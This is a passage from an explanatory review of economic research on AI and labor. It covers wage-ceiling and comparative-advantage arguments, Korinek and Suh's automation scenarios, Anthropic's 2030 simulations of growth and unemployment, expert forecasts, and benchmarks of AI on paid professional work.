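*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) uses the task-based framework that Gans applied to Amodei's argument. Automation lowers the labor share by taking tasks away from workers, but it also makes production cheaper, so people buy more and firms need more labor for the tasks that machines can't do. New tasks for people always raise both the labor share and the demand for workers.

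In the simplest version of such a model, every task takes a fixed share of total spending. If the economy produces 100 and people do tasks worth 60% of it, they earn 60. Machines then take over enough tasks to cut labor's share to 50%. Workers as a group are worse off if output rises to 110, because they earn 55, but better off if it rises to 130, because they earn 65. With output at 110, new tasks that brought labor's share back up to 55% would raise workers' earnings to 60.5, slightly more than they earned at the start.

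In the case Amodei describes, machines also do the new tasks, so nothing brings labor's share of income back up. Total pay could still grow for some time. If the economy grew by 10% a year, the bottom of his range, output would be 61% higher after five years, and labor's share could fall from 60% to 37% before workers as a group earned less than at the start. At 20% growth, the share could fall to 24%. Workers as a group would become poorer only if their share shrank faster than the economy grew, and Amodei doesn't estimate how fast it would shrink.

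The creation of new tasks had already slowed before modern AI. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slow growth of American employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement of labor (especially in manufacturing), fewer new tasks and slower productivity growth. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) argue that a new job only recombines basic mental operations that people have always performed. Prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI models, means deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and judging it. A machine that had mastered all the basic operations could therefore do a new job as soon as the job appeared.

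Two 2026 models show that pay can rise while labor's share of income falls. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that the American labor share fell from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019. Its estimates imply that further automation would still raise average wages, though perhaps not in every sector. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), wages rise as long as AI complements labor but fall if AI is a perfect substitute, even though output per worker keeps growing. The general labor substitute Amodei describes is close to a perfect one, so the wage gains in these models don't apply to it.

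### The wage ceiling

Suppose AI can do an hour of a person's work, to the same standard, for a total cost of *c*, including computing, checking and fixing mistakes. An employer who pays a person more than *c* for that hour could save money by switching to AI, and competitors who switch can charge less. In a competitive market, the wage for that work therefore can't stay above *c*. Workers can look for better pay in other occupations if AI can do only one occupation's work this well, but if it can do all work this well, *c* caps wages in general, except where the law requires a person or customers insist on one.

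A cap on dollar wages doesn't necessarily lower living standards, because cheap AI labor also makes goods cheaper. A worker who earns $30 an hour works 10 hours to buy a $300 basket of goods. If the whole price pays for labor, human or artificial, the price falls in proportion to *c*. If $100 of it pays for land and energy, and their prices don't change, only the other $200 falls.

| Cost of AI for an hour's work (*c*) | Hourly wage | Hours of work to buy the basket, if its price is all labor | Hours of work, if $100 of the price is land and energy |
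|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $30 | 10 | 10 |
| $30 | $30 | 10 | 10 |
| $10 | $10 | 10 | 17 |
| $3 | $3 | 10 | 40 |
| $0.30 | $0.30 | 10 | 340 |

The wage doesn't change until *c* falls below $30. After that, the effect on the worker depends on what it takes to make the goods she buys. If they require only labor, she is no worse off at 30 cents an hour than at $30. If they also require land and energy, she has to work full time for about two months at that wage to buy what 10 hours of work used to buy, or longer if data centers bid up the price of energy.

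The cost of a given amount of AI work has been falling quickly. *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online* (Taylor, 2026) reprints the abstract of a study by Mert Demirer, Andrey Fradkin and Nadav Tadelis, which found that the price of machine intelligence had fallen roughly a thousandfold. But *c* is a market price, so AI that is cheap to run can still be expensive to hire if demand is high. Comparative advantage matters for this reason.

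### Comparative advantage and scarce computing power

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics blogger Noah Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at every task but argues that most people might still have well-paid jobs. He starts from the fact that computing power is finite. An hour of a chip's time used on one job can't be used on another, so using AI for a task has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best thing it could have done instead.

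In Smith's example, a unit of computing power produces $2,000 of value as an electrical engineer or $1,000 as a doctor in the time that a human doctor produces $200. Suppose she would produce only $100 as an engineer. Together they produce $2,200 if AI does the engineering and she sees the patients, but only $1,100 if they swap. AI is five times as good a doctor as she is, so replacing her would take a fifth of its time. That time produces $400 in engineering but only $200 in medicine. Her job is safe until computing power becomes so plentiful that the best remaining use of a unit is worth less than $1,000. If that use is worth $500, replacing her costs $100, and her wage can't stay above that.

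If a unit of computing power costs *p* an hour and does the work of *N* people, the ceiling on a person's hourly wage is *p* ÷ *N*. Smith's argument depends on *p* staying high. Amodei focuses on *N*, replying that the logic starts to break down if AI is thousands of times more productive than people. In the example, if *N* were 5,000 instead of 5 and *p* were still $2,000, the doctor could earn at most 40 cents an hour. For her to earn $20 an hour, the best use of a unit would have to be worth $100,000 an hour.

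Smith thinks that could happen. He argues that a more productive AI makes society richer, and that people's spending then raises the value of AI's best uses. "You can't just keep naming bigger numbers until my argument goes away," he writes. A model by Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who has been on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, partly supports him. The equations in *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) imply that if AI became ten times as efficient at every task, a unit of computing power would be worth ten times as much, but replacing a person would take a tenth as much of it, so the wage would not change. Amodei's "thousands of times" therefore doesn't prove that wages would collapse.

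His point about transaction costs is stronger. If a unit of computing power does the work of 5,000 people, an hour of the doctor's work saves 0.72 seconds of computing time. If the AI needs longer than that to explain the case to her and check her answer, it is more efficient for the AI to see the patient itself, however valuable computing time has become.

People who are no use to AI could still trade with one another. Restrepo uses this possibility to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the work people do, can't make workers poorer as a group. They could always set up a zone without AGI and live as before. He notes that the argument fails if production needs other scarce resources. A farmer in such a zone would need land and fuel, and would have to outbid data centers for them. Restrepo expects AI to expand the supply of both. He adds that total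 income from wages and rents would rise in any case, but that helps only people who own some land.

Smith saw the same danger in 2024 and compared it to what happened to horses. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived, but stables took up city land, and grooms' time had become too valuable to spend on them. People would compete with AI for energy. When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he complained that many readers thought he had promised good jobs however capable AI became. He had meant that good jobs were possible if something limited AI without limiting people, such as a shortage of chips or a law restricting the land and energy that data centers use. Smith's position is much closer to Amodei's than the title of Smith's essay suggests, because good pay would depend on a bottleneck in chip production or on political action.

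Even where comparative advantage holds, it implies only that people have something to sell, and the price may not cover food and rent. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* gives the example of horses, which people still keep for entertainment, but in far smaller numbers than before the car. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss* argues that a few leftover tasks at a fraction of today's wages would satisfy the principle. In practice, wages that low would often mean no job at all. A minimum wage would make it illegal to hire the doctor for 40 cents an hour, and she might not think the pay worth the commute anyway.

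The opposite is also possible, with very few people working but earning good pay. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) assume that a job is a bundle of core tasks and that people keep doing it as long as at least one of those tasks needs a person. In their model, as automation nears completion, total labor income can shrink because fewer such jobs remain, while average pay in those jobs holds steady or rises. Average wages could therefore look good even if most people earned nothing.

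### Economies where machines can do every task

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines can do more demanding tasks over time. At first automation raises wages, because plentiful machines make workers more productive at the remaining tasks. Eventually too few tasks remain for the number of workers, and wages fall until a person earns no more than it would cost to use a machine instead.

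Wages can fall suddenly. In one of their examples, the economy has ten times as much capital as labor, and its tasks depend heavily on one another. Under their formula, the wage climbs to 6.8 times its starting level by the time machines can do 82% of tasks, then falls back to its starting level by the time they can do 91%. Years of rising wages would therefore be poor evidence that a collapse wasn't coming.

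They also simulate four futures in which the stock of capital grows.

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, without end | Rise with output, by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
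| Bout of automation | A large share of tasks quickly, with an endless series of harder ones left over | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

With the parameters Korinek and Suh chose, the wage in the two AGI scenarios collapses and then settles about 64% below its starting level. It stays there while the economy grows by 18% a year, near the top of Amodei's range. The model thus shows that Amodei's combination of very fast growth and severe harm to workers is at least coherent. The simulation is an illustration, though, and Korinek and Suh don't estimate how likely any of the four scenarios is.

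The 64% fall in wages is consistent with Restrepo's claim that AGI can't make workers poorer as a group, because the two results use different baselines. Restrepo compares wages under AGI with wages in an economy that has no computing power, where people do all the work. Korinek and Suh start with workers who already use a good deal of machinery and earn more because of it. In their model too, wages after full automation are no lower than they would be with no automation. But workers can lose the premium they now earn because machines still require human labor, and that premium is most of their pay at Korinek and Suh's starting values.

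In Restrepo's model, long-run wages depend on how much computing power is needed to replicate a person's work. The same wage ceiling applies, but *c* settles at a positive level instead of falling to zero. Output keeps growing with the supply of computing power but wages don't, so labor's share of income approaches zero. If AI also automates science, however, each unit of computing power becomes more productive and the ceiling can rise. Korinek and Suh find that wages can then recover from a collapse and grow without limit, at least until minerals or energy run short.

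How soon labor's share becomes small depends on how much computing power it takes to do one person's work, which nobody knows. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts all AI computing in 2025 at about 10^22, which would match between 10,000 and a million brains, far fewer than the world's eight billion people. But the millions of fast copies in Amodei's definition of powerful AI would each have to run on far less computing power than a brain. If doing one person's work took a ten-thousandth of the lower estimate, the world's AI hardware could already do the work of about 10 billion people.

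### Bottlenecks that keep people valuable

People might escape the ceiling if AI remained unable to do some essential task. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks weak links, because total output can't exceed what the scarcest task allows. Suppose a product needs designing and testing, and more of one can only partly make up for less of the other. In one version of their formula, with 100 units of each task, output is 50. If AI increases design tenfold, output rises to 91. With unlimited design it reaches 100, and only more testing can raise it further. If people do the testing, their work becomes very valuable.

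Charles Jones, one of the two economists, uses desktop computers as a real example in an abstract that Taylor reprints. Each now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive, because a person still has to decide what to calculate.

Jones and Tonetti fit their model to American data since 1950. They find that if automation continues in its historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. They describe these results as preliminary. The direction of the results is more trustworthy than the dates, because they used ChatGPT to identify which tasks firms had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic."

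Weak links protect wages by holding back growth. If people remain essential to many tasks, the economy is unlikely to grow at the 10–20% a year Amodei describes. If it does sustain that rate, machines have probably taken over most of the tasks that were holding it back. Someone who expects both that growth rate and plentiful, well-paid human work needs to explain why people don't slow the economy down, for example because customers want human service for its own sake.

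Critics of the weak-link model mostly question how long the weak links will last. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to this question. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts at least 30% growth by 2040, against 13% in the fastest scenario that Jones considers. The blogger expects AI to be general enough to take over the weak links as well, which is what Amodei means by cognitive breadth. No past machine could do this, so a model fitted to past machines can't settle whether AI will.

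Physical work is the most plausible lasting bottleneck. Moravec's paradox is that things people find easy, like walking across a cluttered room, take machines enormous computing power, while arithmetic takes almost none. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* adds this difference to Restrepo's framework. If essential physical tasks need enough computing power, people keep doing them for a long time and labor keeps a positive share of income. This is permanent only if machines can never do the tasks or the supply of computing power stops growing.

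Restrepo also describes work that survives because it isn't a bottleneck, so the economy can keep growing without more of it. He calls this work supplementary and suggests the arts, hospitality and even academic economics as examples. Owners of computing power might prefer to use it on fusion energy or defense against asteroids than on automating these jobs. Fortune (2026) reported this as an argument that most human work won't be automated, but Restrepo more tentatively calls it an "intriguing possibility." Pay in these jobs wouldn't keep rising, because automating a job would become worthwhile once the wage exceeded the cost of the computing power needed to replace the worker.

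### Which assumptions decide the outcome

The most important assumption in Korinek and Suh's model is how many tasks are left for humans. Wages can rise forever if human work includes an endless supply of harder tasks, but if there is a hardest task, machines eventually become able to do it and wages collapse, however much people save. Korinek and Suh give one reason to expect a limit, which is that the brain's computing capacity is finite. Wages also depend on how many people can do the remaining tasks. If workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of superstars can earn ever more while everyone else's pay falls to the cost of having a machine do the same work. This low-paid group is a formal version of Amodei's "underclass," except that it grows until it includes almost everyone.

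*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) says that two of the last human strengths are checking AI's work and deciding what AI should aim for, and it treats even these as temporary. Both, like an accountant's signature on an audit, could stay valuable without employing many people.

The speed at which capital accumulates matters almost as much. New machines make the remaining workers more productive, so wages depend on how fast machines are built relative to how fast new tasks are found for them. With an endless supply of tasks and Korinek and Suh's parameters, wages grow fastest, at 18% a year, when machines take over 9% of the remaining human tasks annually. Automating 13.5% of those tasks a year halves wage growth, and automating more than 18% makes wages collapse. The thresholds come from illustrative parameters, but they show why the same technology could help workers if it arrived gradually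 and hurt them if it arrived quickly. Amodei treats speed mainly as a source of short-term pain. In this model, automation that stays too fast can lower wages permanently, even if some tasks always need people.

Scarce resources make it harder for wages to keep rising as automation spreads. When Korinek and Suh assume that a fixed resource such as minerals earns 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and after 25 years labor is no longer scarce enough to earn a premium. Edhan and Hellman describe a way that automation can limit itself. Workers' savings help pay for new machines, so automation that cuts workers' incomes too quickly can run short of funds. This limit disappears once machines generate enough income to finance their own expansion, a point they call breakaway.

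The remaining assumption concerns whether buyers want human service. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society reserves for people even though machines could do it, such as the work of priests and judges. If there were enough of these jobs, wages would keep growing even after full automation became possible. Restrepo is more skeptical. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI system matched the best in the world, never tired and knew the patient perfectly. He also asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a better AI doctor for the sake of the human touch. His argument is most persuasive where people care about the result. It is less persuasive for priests, or for the handmade goods in Imas's experiments, because the person doing the work is part of what the customer is buying.

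Governments could also reserve tasks for humans by law. In Korinek and Suh's calculations, if a planner slows automation to maximize wage growth, wages rise exponentially instead of collapsing. The lost output is small at first, but eventually society gives up almost everything that full automation could have produced, and the pressure to lift the limits would grow every year.

A premium for human work also might not reach the people who do it. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) discusses care work, where a professional's presence and responsibility are part of the service. Women, migrants and people on low incomes do a disproportionate share of this work, and they may lack the bargaining power to collect the higher price.

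## Simulations of the US economy to 2030

Anthropic has published a model that converts assumptions about AI into figures for American growth, wages and unemployment. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use it in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* to compare three scenarios to 2030, which they call modest, substantial and extreme change. They say the scenarios are not predictions and assign them no probabilities.

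The Anthropic Institute, part of Amodei's company, published the paper in September 2026. Its five authors include Anton Korinek and Charles Jones, who also worked on the models of wage collapse and weak links, and Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics. Acemoglu, Restrepo and other outside economists commented on a draft, but Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions.

### How the model works

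Korinek and colleagues treat the economy as a huge number of separate pieces of work. Reviewing contracts is a task, for example, and each review is one instance of it, so a firm can use AI for some reviews and not others. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page where visitors can change the model's settings, uses a nurse as its example. AI can't bathe her patient, but it can help her draft discharge instructions and can chart vital signs on its own. It can also create a new task for her, which is checking how well an AI system triages patients.

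The model divides workers into two groups. The cognitive group covers management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62.4% of American workers. In the model, AI affects only this group's tasks, not those of other workers, from electricians to cleaners. The division is crude enough to put registered nurses in the cognitive group, although Anthropic gives nursing as an example of a less exposed job that a displaced coder might take.

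Each scenario combines seven settings.

| Setting for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: share of all human work that AI could do | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Adoption: share of that work for which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Autonomy: share of AI's work that it does without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
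| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Effectiveness of searching for a job in the other group, relative to one's own | 17% | 8% | 4% |
| Share of missing jobs that growing occupations advertise each month | 10% | 25% | 50% |

The simulated effects depend only on the product of capability and adoption, which is 4%, 12% and 30% of all human work in the three scenarios. The mid-2026 estimates of 14% for capability and 10% for adoption imply that people used AI for about 1.4% of their work. If AI could do half of all work but people used it for only a fifth of that, it would affect 10% of work, less than in the substantial scenario. *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark expects this kind of combination of very fast technical progress and slower adoption than most people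 assume.

In the substantial scenario, for example, people use AI for 12% of their work, and human work makes up 60% of the economy's costs, so AI affects about 7% of all costs. A 57% gain on that part raises productivity in the whole economy by about 3%. GDP rises by more, 8.3%, because AI also makes capital more profitable, and the extra investment leaves the capital stock 13.8% larger than it would otherwise be.

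AI does three quarters of the 12% on its own, which takes 9% of work away from people. New tasks add about 2%, so the net loss is nearly 7%. Labor's share of income falls by about the same proportion, from 60% to 56%.

Employers in cognitive occupations cut jobs first by not replacing people who quit, and then by laying people off. The unemployed look for work in both groups, but searching in the other group is less effective because a software engineer can't quickly become an electrician. The 17% in the modest scenario comes from survey data for 2010–2019, when one in seven unemployed people who found a job changed groups. Korinek and colleagues assume lower figures in the other scenarios because managers and professionals change groups much less often than sales and office workers do, and because many displaced workers would be competing for jobs that didn't exist yet. Cognitive pay falls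 gradually, each year closing half the gap between its current level and the level at which employers would have work for everyone.

Korinek and colleagues' projections for cognitive jobs depend largely on their assumption that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. At that value, when AI makes a task 1% cheaper, customers buy only about 0.5% more of it. This rules out the Jevons paradox, so cognitive employment falls in every scenario, and it would fall even if AI only assisted people. Published estimates of this elasticity range from below one to above one, and some reviewers questioned whether the exposed occupations would shrink at all.

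### The three scenarios in 2030

| Result at the start of 2030 | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with the path without AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, workers who began in cognitive occupations | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
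| Cognitive employment, change since mid-2026 | 0% | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Cognitive wage, compared with the path without AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' wage, compared with the path without AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

In the modest scenario, AI adds the equivalent of ten months of ordinary growth. In the substantial scenario, the economy grows faster than it did in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom, and unemployment stays below 5%. But labor's share of income falls by almost as much in four years as it did in the four decades after 1980.

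In the extreme scenario, workers as a group gain almost nothing from AI, even though it makes the economy about a third larger. If output without AI is 100, output with AI is 132.4, and workers receive 45.2% of it. That is about 60, the same as they would have earned without AI, so almost all the gain goes to the owners of capital. Total pay in cognitive occupations ends 31% lower, and a rise in total pay elsewhere nearly offsets this loss. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore cognitive workers' income and still leave the rest of the economy more than 20% ahead.

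Overall unemployment in the extreme scenario is 11.9%, compared with an annual peak of just under 10% after the 2008 financial crisis. The paper's figures imply that other occupations add fewer than 40 jobs for every 100 lost in cognitive occupations, compared with about 70 in the substantial scenario. Wage losses are measured against a path on which wages grow by about 1.7% a year, so a cognitive wage 11.5% below that path is only about 6% lower than in mid-2026.

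Almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. Korinek and colleagues write that nobody can yet rule any of them out. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek says the next year or two will show how quickly AI's abilities and adoption are growing.

Unemployment in the extreme scenario depends heavily on how fast cognitive workers' pay falls, and economists have no agreed estimate of that. If pay adjusted immediately, it would end 42% below the path without AI, and overall unemployment would be only 3.1%. If pay closed a tenth of the gap each year, it would end 2.8% above that path, and unemployment would reach 15.2%. Cognitive workers do badly in either case, so AI could do them serious harm even if unemployment stayed low.

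The extreme scenario also requires a very large investment. By 2030, its capital stock is 56% larger than it would be without AI. At the paper's ratio of $3.50 of capital to each dollar of annual output, that is about $66 trillion more capital, or roughly two years of current US GDP. Korinek and colleagues expect investment to respond quickly because companies can build computing capacity in a year or two and raise money for it worldwide. If investment responded only a third as strongly to higher returns, GDP would be 21% higher than without AI, and the average wage would be 9% lower instead of 10% higher. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, and the amount of investment it requires supports that reading.

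Less capable AI can be worse for workers as a group. Korinek and colleagues combine the capability, adoption and productivity gains of the substantial scenario with the autonomy, slow job search and lack of new tasks of the extreme one. They also assume that investment responds weakly. GDP ends 7.2% higher, but workers' total income falls by an amount equal to 4.3% of GDP.

### Comparison with Amodei's forecast

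The extreme scenario is closest to Amodei's predictions. Its growth rate of 15.4% is in the middle of the 10–20% range that he thinks may be possible. Its unemployment rate of 11.9% is near the bottom of the 10–20% range that Axios attributed to him in May 2025, and the economy reaches it within the five years he allowed. In the substantial scenario, unemployment is below 5%.

Even the extreme scenario doesn't test Amodei's claim about entry-level jobs, because the model has no entry-level jobs. All workers in a group are identical and earn the same wage. If junior jobs made up a quarter of cognitive jobs, half of them could disappear in the extreme scenario while other cognitive employment fell by only about 12%. If they made up 7%, the losses in the substantial scenario would be enough to eliminate half of them. The same total losses could also occur if employers kept junior workers and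 dismissed experienced ones. The model also can't represent employers turning away graduates, because new workers join each group in proportion to its size.

The extreme scenario also assumes weaker AI than Amodei does. In that scenario, AI can do about 80% of cognitive work by 2030 and roughly doubles productivity where people use it. Amodei's powerful AI would be far more capable, and he expects it well before 2030. Someone who accepts his premise could therefore consider the extreme scenario too mild, unless adoption is slow.

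### What the public expects

In August 2026 the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults for the paper, asking when AI would do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. About half (52%) expected AI to run a small online business without employees by 2030, and 39% expected it to make a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery by then, though 40% thought it never would. Respondents also estimated how much people would use AI, how much time it would save, how often it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation.

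The typical respondent expected AI to be able to do six of the eight tasks by 2030, people to use it for 40% of the work it could do, and a displaced worker to need about eight months to find a new occupation. The survey didn't ask for economic forecasts, so Korinek and colleagues ran each person's answers through the model for the 3,259 people who answered every question about 2030. The median results were GDP 8.6% higher than it would be without AI, unemployment of 4.6% and a 4.2% fall in cognitive employment, all close to the substantial scenario. Anthropic's public page gives less precise figures, with GDP 10% higher and unemployment around 5%, and adds that about 10% of respondents hold views in line with the extreme scenario.

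The match with the substantial scenario exists partly because Korinek and colleagues used that scenario's values for everything the survey didn't ask about, such as the number of new tasks. It also depends on how the survey worded its questions. The typical cognitive worker's answers about the eight tasks imply that AI will be able to do 71% of knowledge work by 2030, but when asked about their own jobs, the same workers typically put the share at 27% of their hours. Using that answer for everyone would put AI capability at about 17% of all work, below even the modest scenario.

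### What the model leaves out

Robotics is the missing factor that matters most for Amodei's argument. In the model, displaced office workers can move into physical work, which AI doesn't do, and the people already doing that work get much higher pay. The capable robots Amodei expects would probably raise GDP further, but they would also remove many of these physical jobs, raising unemployment and reducing other workers' wage gains. Korinek and colleagues end their simulations at 2030 largely for this reason.

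The model also has no business cycle. As Nolan points out, it calculates GDP from what the economy can produce and does not account for whether people can afford to buy it. People who lose their jobs spend less, which can lead to more layoffs, so including this effect would lower GDP and raise unemployment. The model also omits spending on data centers, which would have the opposite effect while the building boom lasted. A recession with another cause could also hide the early signs of AI's effects.

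Government responses could change the results in either direction. Lower interest rates or public spending could replace some of the lost demand, and good retraining could help people find work sooner. Axios lists limits on data centers and a pause in AI development among the political obstacles missing from the simulations. Either would reduce both growth and displacement.

In the model, everyone who loses a job keeps looking for another. In reality, some people would retire or give up, so the model probably overstates unemployment for a given loss of jobs. But it understates the cost to individuals, because a displaced worker who changes groups immediately earns the new group's full wage. Displaced workers in past studies typically took pay cuts of 10–20%.

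Growth might be faster than the model projects. Even in the extreme scenario, AI's contribution to research raises the stock of useful ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, because physical work such as experiments still limits progress. Korinek and colleagues say this estimate is probably a lower bound, since discoveries in the model don't lead to further automation.

### Independent forecasts

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) reports a survey from October 2025 to February 2026 that asked people to predict the economy directly. Respondents included 69 economists, 52 AI experts and 38 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The economists gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The rapid scenario assumes more advanced AI than the extreme scenario does, because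 it includes capable robots.

The economists forecast average growth over five years, so the table converts the GDP figures of Korinek and colleagues to the same measure.

| Forecast or scenario | Average GDP growth a year, 2025–2029 | Unemployment in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists, overall | 2.5% | 5% |
| Economists, if AI progress is rapid | 3.3% | 6% |
| Modest scenario | 2.3% | 3.9% |
| Substantial scenario | 3.7% | 4.6% |
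| Extreme scenario | 7.9% | 11.9% |

Even if AI progress is rapid, the typical economist expects growth slightly below that of the substantial scenario. AI experts and superforecasters are only slightly more optimistic, expecting 3.7%. To explain their forecasts, economists most often cite slow adoption, pointing out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also expect white-collar workers, whom Karger and colleagues define more narrowly than the cognitive group, to remain about a fifth of the labor force.

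The gap is smaller for employment than for unemployment, because the economists expect many people to stop looking for work. In their rapid forecast, labor force participation falls from 62.6% of adults to about 59%, which would leave about 56% of adults in work. If participation stayed at 62%, the extreme scenario would leave about 55% in work. About a third of the fall in participation also appears in their forecast for slow AI progress, so AI is not the only cause.

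These forecasts are a useful check because they don't come from an AI company, but only a small share of the invited experts took part, and just two of the economists came from the group chosen for being well known. Opinions about the rapid scenario also varied widely. The economists' combined forecasts give an 80% chance that average growth falls between 1.2% and 6.4%, a range that excludes the extreme scenario.

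Nolan reports that the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas dismissed predictions of double-digit growth in the next decade. Moll, who reviewed a draft of the Anthropic paper, argues that such growth would require automation to spread faster than before, AI to start improving itself, and people to keep buying whatever AI makes cheap, with no major cyber incident to destroy trust. He suspects that people in the AI industry are extrapolating from their own work to the rest of the economy.

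Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed about the long run mostly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they had different views of how fast AI would improve. Better AI models alone are therefore unlikely to resolve the disagreement. Evidence about how employers use the models, and what happens to their staff, would help more.

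## Tests of AI on real work and records of its use

Researchers can already check three claims behind Amodei's forecast. He argues that AI is moving toward doing whole jobs because its weaknesses don't last, that it overtakes less able workers first, and that businesses are adopting it faster than any earlier technology.

### Tests built from paid work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI models, that OpenAI built from 44 mostly digital occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a price quote in Excel. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compare a model's work with a professional's, both unlabeled,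 and choose the better one or declare a tie.

In the first results, from 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, with experts rating 47.6% of its work as good as or better than the professional's. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reports a top score of 84.9% by April 2026, and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. These scores include ties, and the judgments are noisy, since human experts agree with each other only 71% of the time.

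*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a harder test, made up of 240 complete freelance projects, mostly from the online platform Upwork. The projects include animations, floor plans, web games and data analysis. The freelancers took 29 hours on average, and the median project cost $200. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best system, Manus, passed on 2.5% of the projects, worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Some failures were crude, such as an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes.

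The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the July 2026 results. Claude Fable 5 passed on 15.8% of the projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. So GPT-5.5 equaled or beat professionals on about 85% of the tasks in one test and 6% of the projects in the other.

The kind of work explains much of the difference. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, while the Remote Labor Index has many visual and audio projects. The models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They could finish hours of coding or digital art in minutes, but they couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, tasks a skilled person does quickly. Researchers call such uneven abilities "jagged."

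Two further tests are closer to ordinary office work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes APEX-Agents, whose 480 tasks come from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, almost exactly the fields Amodei names. In these tasks, an AI agent (a model that carries out a series of steps with software) has to find what it needs among irrelevant and half-finished files. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers 122 long professional tasks with results that graders can verify.

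| Test | Average time for a person | Best score in the first results (2025) | Newest score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours | 47.6% | 84.9% (April) |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | 2.5% | 15.8% (July) |
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | – | 30% (February) |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | – | – | 45.9% (autumn) |

The percentages aren't comparable between tests because each test defines success differently. Snorkel AI also tested newer models, including Gemini 4 Carbon, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The scores on the other three tests probably understate what AI could do by late 2026.

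### How quickly the weaknesses go away

Amodei writes that AI companies fix nearly every weakness that users notice, often within a few months. Some fixes are faster. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 left black squares in more than half of the PDF files it made. A prompt telling the model to check its work eliminated the squares, but it reduced the share of PowerPoint files with severe formatting errors only from 86% to 64%.

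The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in less than a year, partly because testing conditions improved. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had an hour for each project and little of the software they needed. By July 2026, agents had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent criticized their drafts. Better models clearly mattered too. Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even after the set-up was first improved, and in July Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 with the same kind of tools. However, Fable 5 had a spending limit of $150 a project, compared with $50 for the other models. The higher limit is large relative to the $200 a freelancer might earn for a project.

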